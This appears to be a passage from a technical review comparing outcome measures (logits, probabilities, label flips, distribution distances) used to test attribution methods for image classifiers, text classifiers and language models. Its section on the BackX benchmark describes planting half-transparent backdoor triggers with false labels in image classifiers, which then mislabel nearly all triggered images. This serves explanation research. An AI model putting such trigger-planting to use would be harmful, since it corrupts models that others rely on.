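Each explanation did better on the quantity it was computed for, which is nearly a mathematical certainty. If each pixel can change only up to a small enough fixed limit, following the sign of a quantity's gradient raises that quantity as much as possible. Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected" for this reason. The experiment therefore cannot show that either explanation is more faithful. It does show that in real networks the two gradients point in different enough directions for the outcomes to disagree. If the rivals' logits had barely responded to the changes, the plain gradient would have raised the probability almost as much as the contrastive one.

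### Telling similar birds apart

Wang and Wang's other main experiment is closer to a normal removal test. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced it on a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird. They computed one heatmap from the logit and another from the probability, kept the regions that each heatmap marked as positive, and blurred the rest. They changed the same number of pixels for both heatmaps, then repeated the test, keeping only the negative regions.

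Their outcome was the explained class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, which is p(1) / (p(1) + p(2)) for the top class. Keeping the positive regions should raise this share, and keeping the negative regions should lower it. The table gives the averages with blurring. Linear approximation multiplies each activation by its gradient, and XGradCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method and explained class | Original image | Positive regions kept: logit | Positive regions kept: probability | Negative regions kept: logit | Negative regions kept: probability |
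|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Grad-CAM, second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |
| Linear approximation, top class | 0.712 | 0.695 | 0.789 | 0.419 | 0.274 |
| Linear approximation, second class | 0.288 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.390 | 0.211 |
| XGradCAM, top class | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.847 | 0.422 | 0.248 |
| XGradCAM, second class | 0.288 | 0.504 | 0.785 | 0.393 | 0.169 |

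Explaining the probability did better than explaining the logit in every comparison. With linear approximation, keeping the regions that the logit explanation marked as positive for the top class slightly lowered that class's share, from 0.712 to 0.695. Replacing the blur with black or with the average colour did not change the pattern. In the original study, the Grad-CAM result for the top bird class was almost the same (0.752 against 0.845), and explaining the probability also did better on aircraft, food, flowers and cars.

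This experiment varies the explained output and keeps the outcome fixed, so it doesn't test the effect of changing the outcome. The outcome also favours contrastive explanations, because the split of probability between the top two classes depends only on the difference between their logits, which is the kind of difference these explanations target. The logit explanations might have done better if the testers had measured the top class's raw logit, but neither study's table reports it.

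The averages also cover only images where the second class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on the remaining images, where the top class's share averaged 0.985 before blurring. Keeping the positive regions gave nearly the same share for both explanations, 0.981 for logits and 0.979 for probabilities. Keeping the negative regions still favored the probability explanation, which gave a lower share (0.351) than the logit explanation (0.442).

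They offer two reasons for the near tie. When no rival class stands out, the weighted average covers many unlikely classes whose heatmaps partly cancel. The heatmap of a dominant class also tends to be three or four times as strong as the others, so subtracting the others changes little. The choice of explained output therefore seems to matter most when the classifier gives similar classes close probabilities.

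All these results come from convolutional networks. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, most of the heatmaps had no apparent relation to the image. An alternative based on the transformer's attention weights worked better. In a photograph that was ambiguous for the model, the version using probabilities separated rice from noodles more sharply than the version using logits, but they did not measure this effect.

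### A benchmark with planted triggers

Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark, BackX, so that they would know the right explanation in advance. They train a classifier on a set of images, some of which have an added pattern, the trigger, and a false label. The classifier learns to give the false label whenever an image contains the trigger. With a half-transparent trigger, it did so for 100 per cent of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 99.8 per cent from ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 94.3 to 92.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4 to 71.7 per cent on ImageNet.

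An attribution for the false label should therefore highlight the trigger. To test an attribution, Yang and colleagues replace its highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If those pixels cover the trigger, the classifier returns to its original answer. Because the replacement pixels come from the same photograph, the altered image looks much more natural than one with greyed-out patches.

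They score the result in several ways. Attack success rate is the percentage of images that still get the false label. Trigger recall is the fraction of the trigger's pixels that the attribution selected, and does not involve the classifier's response at all. It can penalise a faithful attribution if the classifier relies on only part of the trigger. The fractional logit change is, for the false label,

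(repaired − clean) / (triggered − clean)

where each term is the label's logit on that version of the image. It is 1 if the repair did nothing and 0 if it removed the trigger's whole effect. Yang and colleagues combine this with a similar fraction for the true label, whose logit should recover, and compute the same score from probabilities.

They tested nine attribution methods in three families:

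- **CAM-based:** Grad-CAM and FullGrad.
- **Gradient-based:** plain gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- **Integration-based:** Integrated Gradients and three variants called IG-Uniform, AGI and LPI.

Whether it was better to explain logits or probabilities depended on the family of explanation method. CAM-based methods generally did better with probabilities, and integration-based methods did better with logits. For gradient-based methods, neither output was consistently better on attack success. Both gradient-based and integration-based methods located the trigger better with logits. Wang and Wang had likewise concluded that logit explanations are better at locating objects and probability explanations are better at telling classes apart.

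These preferences are the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas recommended for both Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The Grad-CAM results may conflict because BackX uses only the ranking of the pixels, which the vanishing scale factor doesn't affect. For Integrated Gradients, a possible reason is that a probability often changes mainly over a short stretch of the path from the blank image to the real one, so the gradients from that stretch dominate the attribution, while a logit can change along the whole path. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

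The gap between explaining logits and explaining probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes. Eriksson and colleagues describe a cancellation among many unlikely rival classes, which could produce the same effect.

Yang and colleagues then compared the methods by both fractional logit change and fractional probability change, and report that performance stayed consistent within each dataset. They show this in charts but give no rank correlation, so the evidence is only for broad agreement. In their wider comparison, they single out integration-based methods on the logit measure, and both gradient-based and integration-based methods on the probability measure. They also describe their final set-up inconsistently, with integration-based methods explaining logits in the main text but probabilities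 in an appendix.

### Why the outcome mattered in one study and not the other

The two studies altered their images in different ways. Wang and Wang moved each image along the explanation's gradient, which gives every explanation the best chance of scoring highest on the quantity it explains. BackX uses the explanation only to decide which pixels to restore. Two attributions with quite different values can select nearly the same pixels and so get similar scores, whichever outcome is measured.

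The trigger also tends to push the outcomes in the same direction. It raises the false label above the true one, so removing it lowers the false label's logit and raises the true label's. Suppose the false and true labels have logits of 12 and 4 with the trigger, and 2 and 9 without it. One attribution undoes half of the change, leaving 7 and 6.5, and another undoes four fifths, leaving 4 and 8. The remaining fractions of the trigger's effect are 0.50 and 0.20 on the false label's logit, and 0.62 and 0.02 on its probability if these are the only two classes. The second attribution scores better on both. The two measures can still disagree on a single image if one repair lowers the false label's logit further and another restores more of the true label's. If the first left 5 and 4 and the second left 6 and 9, the first would score better on the false label's logit and the second on its probability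 (0.05 against 0.73).

BackX's logit score is also partly contrastive. It rises when the false label's logit falls and when the true label's logit recovers, so an attribution that lowered every logit equally would raise one half of the score and lower the other. By contrast, Wang and Wang measured only the target's logit.

The studies are therefore compatible. Logits and probabilities should usually agree when the removed features strongly favour one class over another, but may disagree when the features support several classes at once. This would be fairly easy to check by planting a trigger that raises two similar classes together, or by running the bird experiment with both outcomes and comparing confident images with ambiguous ones.

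### Deletion and insertion tests

Most comparisons of image attributions use the deletion and insertion tests that *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the probability drop sharply early on, so the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good explanation gives a large area.

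Petsiuk and colleagues chose different ways of hiding pixels for the two tests. For insertion, they found that sharp-edged regions on a plain background could mislead the classifier, which might classify an oval region as a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Later papers also call their tests deletion and insertion, but they don't all measure the same outcome. *Learn to Rank* (2026) keeps the probability and trains a network to produce attributions that score well on it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, cite Petsiuk and colleagues for their tests but measure logits. They explain in an appendix that they removed the softmax so that other classes would not affect the score, and divided each logit by its value on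 the original image. *TimeREISE* (2022), which explains time-series classifiers, computes its deletion and insertion scores from classification accuracy.

Even without reading the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper, a reader could tell from the CIFAR-10 results that the scores were not computed from probabilities. Their best method has a deletion score of −0.899 and an insertion score of 1.514, but the area under a probability curve must be between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, the same method's deletion score is 0.145, which could easily be mistaken for a score computed from probabilities.

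Dividing by the original logit creates another problem, because a logit has no fixed zero. If deletion lowers a logit from 10 to 4, the score at that point is 0.4. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but raises the score to 14/20, or 0.7.

Because probabilities saturate, a probability test gives higher scores to attributions that raise the class above the others early, while a logit test can also give higher scores for later gains. As with AOPC, the scores are averaged over many steps, so the two tests could rank attributions differently even on a single image. None of these papers reports both outcomes for the same deletions, although doing so would take very little extra computation.

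Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in the widely used PyTorch library usually end without a softmax layer, so they output logits. Researchers who apply a standard attribution tool to such a model explain its logits, even if the method's inventors meant it for probabilities. They can make the same mistake when scoring a deletion test.

### Why ROAR is a different test

An image with a large grey patch is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the probability may fall because of the patch itself rather than the missing pixels. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) is meant to solve this problem. In every training and test image, the tester removes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, then trains a new classifier on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large loss of accuracy is evidence in favour of the attribution.

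ROAR can rank attribution methods differently from a deletion test that measures probability, but this would not show that the choice between accuracy and probability matters, because ROAR also changes the model by retraining it. Yang and colleagues object to the retraining because the attribution was supposed to explain the original classifier.

Suppose every photograph of a fire engine shows both red paint and a ladder, and the original classifier uses only the paint. An attribution that highlights the paint is faithful, and deleting the paint sharply lowers the original classifier's probability for "fire engine". A classifier retrained on images without the paint can learn to recognise the ladder and lose hardly any accuracy. The attribution then scores poorly on ROAR, because ROAR measures whether the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. Changing only the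 outcome variable would mean computing accuracy and probability from the same classifier, either the original or the retrained one.

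## For text models, do probability drops and label flips rank attribution methods alike?

Tests of text attributions usually measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, but some researchers count label flips instead. The two kinds of test can disagree about which attribution method is best. However, in most published comparisons the testers also changed which words they removed or how, so the choice of outcome may not have caused the disagreement.

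### Two label-flip tests

Both flip tests delete tokens in the order that an attribution ranks them. Decision Flip – Most Informative Token (top-token flip) deletes only the top-ranked token and records whether the model's answer changes. Decision Flip – Fraction of Tokens (flip fraction) keeps deleting until the answer changes and records the fraction of tokens deleted. A lower flip fraction is better, and the score is 1 if the answer never changes.

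The flip fraction and the average probability drop can rank two attribution methods differently on a single sentence, even when the tester computes both measures from the same deletions. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answer for a ten-word sentence. The table shows invented probabilities of that answer as the tester deletes the words that each of two attribution methods ranks highest.

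| Words deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The average probability drop over the five deletions is 0.424 for A and 0.318 for B, so A scores better on that measure. But B has the better flip fraction (0.3 against 0.5), because the answer changes after three deletions in B's order and only after five in A's. They tie on the top-token flip because neither first deletion changes the answer.

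### Six tests compared

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) made the best-known comparison of flip tests with probability tests in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They trained two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN), on sentences from film reviews, on whole film reviews and on news articles in four topics. They examined six faithfulness tests: the two flip tests, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and two that correlate the tokens' importance scores with the probabilities measured as tokens are removed (CORR) or added back (MONO).

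The paper's opening example is the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The flip fraction ranked LIME first of four attribution methods and word omission last. Word omission scores each token by how much the probability falls when that token alone is deleted. Sufficiency, which is based on probabilities, put word omission first and LIME last. But sufficiency keeps the top-ranked tokens, while the flip fraction deletes them, so the disagreement could come from the intervention rather than from the choice between flips and probabilities. The example is also only one sentence.

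To decide which tests to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced a measure called diagnosticity. They paired an explanation from a real attribution method with one made of random scores for the same text, and counted how often each test preferred the real one. They used 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Test | Outcome | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
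| Comprehensiveness | Probability | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Probability | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| MONO | Probability | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| CORR | Probability | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Flip fraction | Label | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Top-token flip | Label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

They concluded that flip tests are less effective than probability-based tests, and recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness and the flip fraction are the most useful pair to compare here because both delete the top-ranked tokens. Comprehensiveness did better on every dataset with both classifiers, although it deletes tokens at five fixed cut-offs and the flip fraction deletes them one at a time.

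The top-token flip scores far below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, mostly because of ties. Deleting one token rarely changes the answer. Chan and colleagues cite a rate of at most 14 per cent for the best methods of the time. If neither the real explanation nor the random one causes a flip, they tie, and diagnosticity counts this as a failure. Giving half credit for ties would raise the BERT figure to at most 54 per cent, which it would reach only if a random explanation never caused a flip that the real one missed.

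So a single top-token flip is very weak evidence about a single explanation. But a benchmark averages over many inputs, so the test can still work there. Suppose one method's top token flips the answer on 14 per cent of inputs and a random token does so on 5 per cent. With 1,000 inputs for each, the gap would be about seven times its standard error. Low diagnosticity means flip tests need more data, but it doesn't show that they would rank attribution methods differently once they had enough.

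The flip fraction also has a weakness that more data would not fix. Chan and colleagues point out that flips are less likely when the classifier gives an empty text the same label as the full text. If it labels an empty text "positive", for example, a positive review may never flip, regardless of the attribution method.

### Must a real method beat a random one?

Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that real attribution methods are nearly always more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues argue this is very likely because real methods, unlike random scores, use information from the model. They prove that if the real explanation is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value.

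This guarantee is only useful if ε is small. A perfect test would score about 1 − ε, because it would correctly rank the random explanation higher whenever that explanation was better. If real explanations were worse than random ones a third of the time, a perfect test would score 67 per cent, about what the flip fraction scored on BERT, and a test that scored 77 per cent would be making mistakes.

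Some evidence suggests that real methods do lose this often. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original score remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and attribution method, the attribution beat fewer than half of the random sets on average. Fourteen of those 18 involved gradients.

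Half of these 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, so many of the losses were narrow. The lowest was 29.5 per cent. The results also depended heavily on the intervention. For Llama 3.2, on a task of judging how two sentences relate, attention beat 86.4 per cent of the random sets when the testers deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6 per cent when they replaced those tokens with text from other examples. The win rate also comes from a faithfulness test, so a rate below one half could mean that either the attribution or the test is bad.

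Diagnosticity can also vary greatly between studies of nominally the same test. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured it for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and got an average of only 39.4 per cent. They used different attribution methods and some different datasets. Their formula also counts any rise in probability as zero, so two explanations tie if removing the top tokens of each raises the probability. This may explain part of the gap.

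Zhao and Aletras then replaced deletion with a softer intervention that randomly blanks parts of each token's internal representation, blanking more for tokens with higher scores. The average rose to 52.9 per cent. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a blank input, had beaten random scores 37.2 per cent of the time under deletion, the second-lowest rate of five methods. Under the softer intervention it beat them 56.1 per cent of the time, the highest rate. Both tests measured a probability drop, so the change in ranking came from the intervention alone.

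A safer way to check a test is to use explanations that are known to get worse. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) did this for a logistic regression on synthetic tabular data, where the model's coefficients determine the right attributions. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations between rows, so that more of them belonged to the wrong input. A good test should give steadily worse scores as this share grows. A test that tracked the model's overall performance as features were perturbed did so, but one that measured the average change in the predicted probability did not. The two tests also perturb the features differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome variable either, but the same check would work for label flips.

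### The reachable range of an average probability drop

AOPC, the average of the probability drops over successive removals, has a problem when researchers compare different models. For a text of N words,

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [p(c | x) − p(c | x without the top i words)], where the sum runs over i = 1 to N.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the highest and lowest scores any ranking of the words could get depend on the model and the input. They illustrate this with two simple models that add up the contributions of four features. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing them one by one, from largest contribution to smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by a total of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average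 of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher score because its model relies mainly on one feature.

Edin and colleagues suspect that flip tests have the same flaw, and their example supports this. If the answer flips when the output falls below 0.5, flipping it takes two removals for the first model and one for the second. The models' flip fractions are 0.50 and 0.25, although neither explanation could be improved.

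The range differs a lot in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For texts of up to 12 words, they found the two limits by trying every order of removal. For longer texts they used a beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising ones.

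On one input and one model, rescaling cannot change which attribution method wins, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. It can change the winner after averaging, as these invented scores show:

| | Reachable range | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, AOPC | 0 to 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Input 2, AOPC | 0 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
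| Mean AOPC | | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Mean normalised AOPC | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

B has the better raw average because it does better on input 2, where the scores can vary more. Rescaling gives the two inputs equal ranges, and A then has the better average.

Rescaling rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods but often changed the ranking of models. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after rescaling with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same. The "models" columns give the correlation for rankings of different models with the same attribution method, and the "methods" columns give it for rankings of attribution methods on the same model.

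| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, models | Comprehensiveness, methods | Sufficiency, models | Sufficiency, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.81 means that roughly one pair in ten changed places, and 0.25 means more than a third did. The changes between models could be large. On the short Yelp reviews, one attribution method scored 0.61 on one model and 0.51 on another before exact rescaling, and 0.69 and 0.84 after it.

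Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models, and they question those studies' conclusions. They consider rescaling unnecessary for ranking attribution methods on a single model. Their correlations mostly support this, although a few averages changed order. Rescaling leaves the probabilities unchanged, so rankings can change even when the tester keeps the same outcome and intervention.

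### Flip rates and distances between distributions

*Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) provides more recent evidence. This report cited the same paper earlier, under its other title, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, for its argument about Value Zeroing. Grad-ELLM is also the name of their attribution method, which combines a language model's attention with the gradients of the next token's logit. Huang and Chan compared it with seven other methods and with random scores, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

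In their flip test, they deleted the top-ranked tokens in steps of 5 per cent, plotted the share of texts whose label had changed, and took the area under the curve. In their other test, the outcome was the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token distributions before and after the intervention:

H = √(½ Σ (√p(k) − √p′(k))²), where the sum runs over all tokens k.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Like KL divergence, it does not show whether the change made the original answer less likely. Huang and Chan divide it by the distance produced by blanking the whole input.

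The table gives the average scores on IMDb (film reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences from reviews), the two datasets with both tests. Higher is better in every column, and the numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Attribution method | Llama, label flips | Llama, distance | Mistral, label flips | Mistral, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.324 (1) | 0.204 (9) | 0.316 (2) | 0.082 (9) |
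| Attention | 0.313 (2) | 0.270 (5) | 0.335 (1) | 0.273 (8) |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.288 (3) | 0.367 (2) | 0.297 (3) | 0.497 (2) |
| Input × Gradient | 0.266 (4) | 0.266 (7) | 0.260 (6) | 0.350 (5) |
| Layer Gradient × Activation | 0.266 (5) | 0.265 (8) | 0.260 (5) | 0.348 (6) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 (6) | 0.268 (6) | 0.261 (4) | 0.347 (7) |
| Random scores | 0.249 (7) | 0.370 (1) | 0.249 (9) | 0.589 (1) |
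| Integrated Gradients | 0.242 (8) | 0.285 (3) | 0.258 (7) | 0.362 (4) |
| Plain gradients | 0.234 (9) | 0.275 (4) | 0.257 (8) | 0.368 (3) |

The two tests tend to rank the methods in opposite orders. The rank correlation between them is −0.48 for Llama and −0.73 for Mistral, and it stays negative (−0.38 and −0.62) without the random scores. Several methods in the middle are almost tied, so their exact places mean little, but Value Zeroing goes from first or second place to last.

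This comparison changes the intervention as well as the outcome variable. A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, whereas the distance test blanks each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Both rank the words the same way, so a deletion test gives both the same result. The distance test would blank the first word 90 per cent of the time for the first method and 60 per cent for the second.

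Huang and Chan adjust the scores so that every method blanks the same expected share of the text, and they average over many such shares. Without the adjustment, methods with generally higher scores would keep or remove more words. On IMDb with Llama, for example, random scores would keep about 80 words on average and Value Zeroing would keep about 8. Even with the adjustment, a method that spreads its scores over many words produces different altered texts from one that concentrates them on a few. Huang and Chan say that one reason Grad-ELLM does worse on deletion is that it spreads its scores widely.

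There is reason to doubt the distance test, because a test that ranks random scores above every real method fails by the standard of diagnosticity. Huang and Chan suggest that random blanking disrupts Mistral more than Llama because Mistral relies more on the whole context. This doesn't explain why random scores also come first, narrowly, for Llama on the film reviews. There is some reason to doubt the flip test too, since Integrated Gradients and plain gradients do worse than random scores on Llama.

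Averaging over more datasets would not answer the question. Huang and Chan also ran the distance test on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where scores for Llama reach 2.46. No score on the film reviews is above 0.43, so BoolQ largely determines the overall average. A score can exceed 1 because it is divided by the shift in the distribution from blanking all of the text, and blanking only part of the text sometimes causes a larger shift.

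### Does Value Zeroing lose its advantage under flips?

Value Zeroing has a theoretical advantage on deletion tests that measure probability, but only in a narrow case. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) make this point about leave-one-out, which scores each part of a text by how much the log-probability falls when only that part is removed. No method can beat leave-one-out on a log-probability test that removes one part, because its scores are the test results. They make this claim only for tests that remove one part.

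With two or more removals, the guarantee fails. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough to keep the answer positive. Deleting one changes nothing, so a method that tests words one at a time gives both a score of zero. Another method could rank them first, and deleting both would then cause a much larger drop. The deletion test here removes 5 per cent of the tokens at each step, which is many tokens in a long review.

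The results don't show Value Zeroing doing much worse under flips either. It came first on Llama and second to attention on Mistral. Huang and Chan report only flips, not the probabilities from the same deletions, so we can't tell whether it would have done even better on probability.

Value Zeroing lost its advantage on the distance test, but another of their experiments suggests that the intervention was at least partly responsible. They repeated the test with the model's attention held fixed at its values for the original text, so that blanking a token removed its content without redirecting attention to other tokens. On Llama, Value Zeroing then had the highest comprehensiveness-style score, averaged over five datasets, whereas it had ranked eighth of nine without this restriction. On Mistral, it ranked only in the middle. One of the other methods differed between the two comparisons,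 but both used the Hellinger distance as the outcome.

### Attributing generated text

A summary or a long answer has no single label to flip, so the most common choice is to keep the original response and measure how its log-probability changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this to test which sentences of a document led a model to write a particular statement. They remove the k sentences that an attribution ranks highest and compute how much the log-probability of the original response falls when the model is given only the question and the remaining sentences. They call this the top-k log-probability drop.

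Plain probabilities would hardly work for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, so a benchmark that averaged probability drops would depend almost entirely on the short responses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a test called the linear datamodeling score. They remove random sets of sentences, add up the attribution scores of the sentences that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities of the original response. Rank correlation depends only on order, so the score is the same whether the tester records probability, log-probability or log-odds.

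ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response based on which sentences are present, and uses the model's weights as attribution scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and a linear model's predictions can fall outside that range. When the response has a small probability, its log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal, so ContextCite explains almost exactly the quantity that the top-k test measures.

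Log-probability tests can still rank methods differently depending on whether they sum or average the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Suppose removing method A's top sentences lowers the total log-probability of a 50-token summary by 5.0 and that of a 5-token answer by 1.0. Removing method B's top sentences lowers them by 2.5 and 3.0. A has the larger mean drop across the two responses if the tokens are summed (3.0 against 2.75), but B has the larger mean drop if they are averaged within each response (0.325 against 0.15). Cohen-Wang and colleagues sum the tokens. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), which cites their test, uses an average log-likelihood.

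A distance between distributions also measures changes in the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't write. If a token keeps its probability of 0.5 while the other 0.5 moves from one alternative to another, the token's log-probability doesn't change, but the Hellinger distance is 0.71. For generated text, Huang and Chan measured this distance at every fifth token of the response and averaged the results. On Llama, Value Zeroing had the lowest score of nine methods for answers to questions about stories (0.398) and the highest for biographies (2.396). When results differ this much between two datasets on the same outcome, it would be hard to tell how much a change of outcome contributed.

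The third option is to let the model write a new response and compare it with the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns a response into a number for this purpose a scalarizer. One of theirs is the average log-probability of the original tokens. The others need only the text that the model writes:

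- **Embedding similarity** compares one vector for each whole text.
- **BERTScore** is another measure of how similar the two texts are.
- **BARTScore** is the log-probability that a separate model gives the original response when shown the new one.
- **An entailment score** measures how strongly the original response implies the new one, according to another model.

Text comparisons can disagree with log-probability because a response can change its wording without changing its meaning. Suppose a model answers "The bridge opened in 1932" from a short document. Removing one sentence from the document lowers the probability of "The" as the first word from 0.9 to 0.2, and the model now writes "It opened in 1932". Removing a different sentence lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.95 to 0.45, and the model writes "1923" instead. If the probabilities of the other words stay the same, the log-probability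 of the original answer falls by 1.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. An entailment score should fall more in the second case, since only that removal changes the date.

When the model always writes its most probable token, text comparisons have thresholds, as label flips do. If the probability of "1932" had fallen only to 0.60, the model would have written the same answer, and none of the text-only scores would have changed. A text score can therefore miss a sentence that the model relies on when another part of the document keeps the answer unchanged.

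Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the explanations that different scalarizers produce for summaries and answers to questions. Some text-only scalarizers gave explanations very close to those based on log-probability, though this depended on the model and the task. If two scalarizers give nearly the same explanation, the choice between them can hardly matter, whatever the tester measures afterwards. But the comparison used scalarizers to define the output being explained, so it doesn't show that log-probability and text similarity would rank attribution methods alike when used as outcomes.

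In one study, human raters judged some scalarizers and attribution methods to be more faithful than others that the automatic evaluation had rated as similar. Since people cannot see how a model reached its answer, their ratings may partly reflect how plausible the explanations seemed.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* tests attribution methods with both kinds of outcome, using the top-k log-probability drop and a consistency score based on BERTScore. On one dataset, removing the three top-ranked segments lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.917 for the paper's own method, 0.879 for SHAP, 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random choices. On another, the paper's method and SHAP were almost tied at 0.994 and 0.992, with ContextCite at 0.719 and random choices at 0.269. Log-probability remained a standard choice in July 2026, when *How Context Attribution Handles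 What the Model Already Knows* described the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score as the existing tests. Both re-score the original response without generating what the model would write instead.

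## Which model components look important under logits, probabilities and KL divergence?

Researchers use activation patching to find out which components of a model matter for an answer, and the results can depend on the outcome they measure. Zhang and Nanda directly compared logits, probabilities and KL divergence on small language models. They found most of the strongest components with all three outcomes, but with probability they missed some components that make the right answer less likely.

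### Three runs and three formulas

To patch an activation, the tester needs two prompts with different answers. Zhang and Nanda's example is "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt, answer "Paris") and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt, answer "Rome"). The tester then runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run:** run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
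3. **Patched run:** run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.

The tester repeats the third run for each component. A component's effect is how far its clean activation brings the output back towards the clean run. With r for the clean answer and r′ for the corrupted one, the formulas are:

- **Probability:** p(r) in the patched run − p(r) in the corrupted run
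- **Logit difference:** (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is z(r) − z(r′) in that run
- **KL divergence:** KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched), where each term measures how far the second run's output distribution is from the clean one

A positive effect means that the patch moved the output towards the clean run, and a negative effect means that it moved the output away. Here is an example with invented logits, treating all other tokens as one option:

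| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of everything else | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.936 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.017 |
| Patched | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.450 |

The probability effect is 0.433. The logit difference rises from −4 to 0, halfway to 4, so its effect is 0.50. The KL divergence from the clean run falls from 3.7 to 0.6, an effect of 3.1.

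Testers can also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Patching in clean activations shows whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while patching in corrupted ones shows whether the model needs it. If the model needs two components together, corrupting either one ruins the answer, but restoring either one alone does nothing, so patching in clean activations one component at a time would miss both, whichever outcome variable is used.

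### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Earlier researchers had proposed that a language model looks up a fact at the last token of the subject's name, in its early and middle MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position, and measured probability and logit difference.

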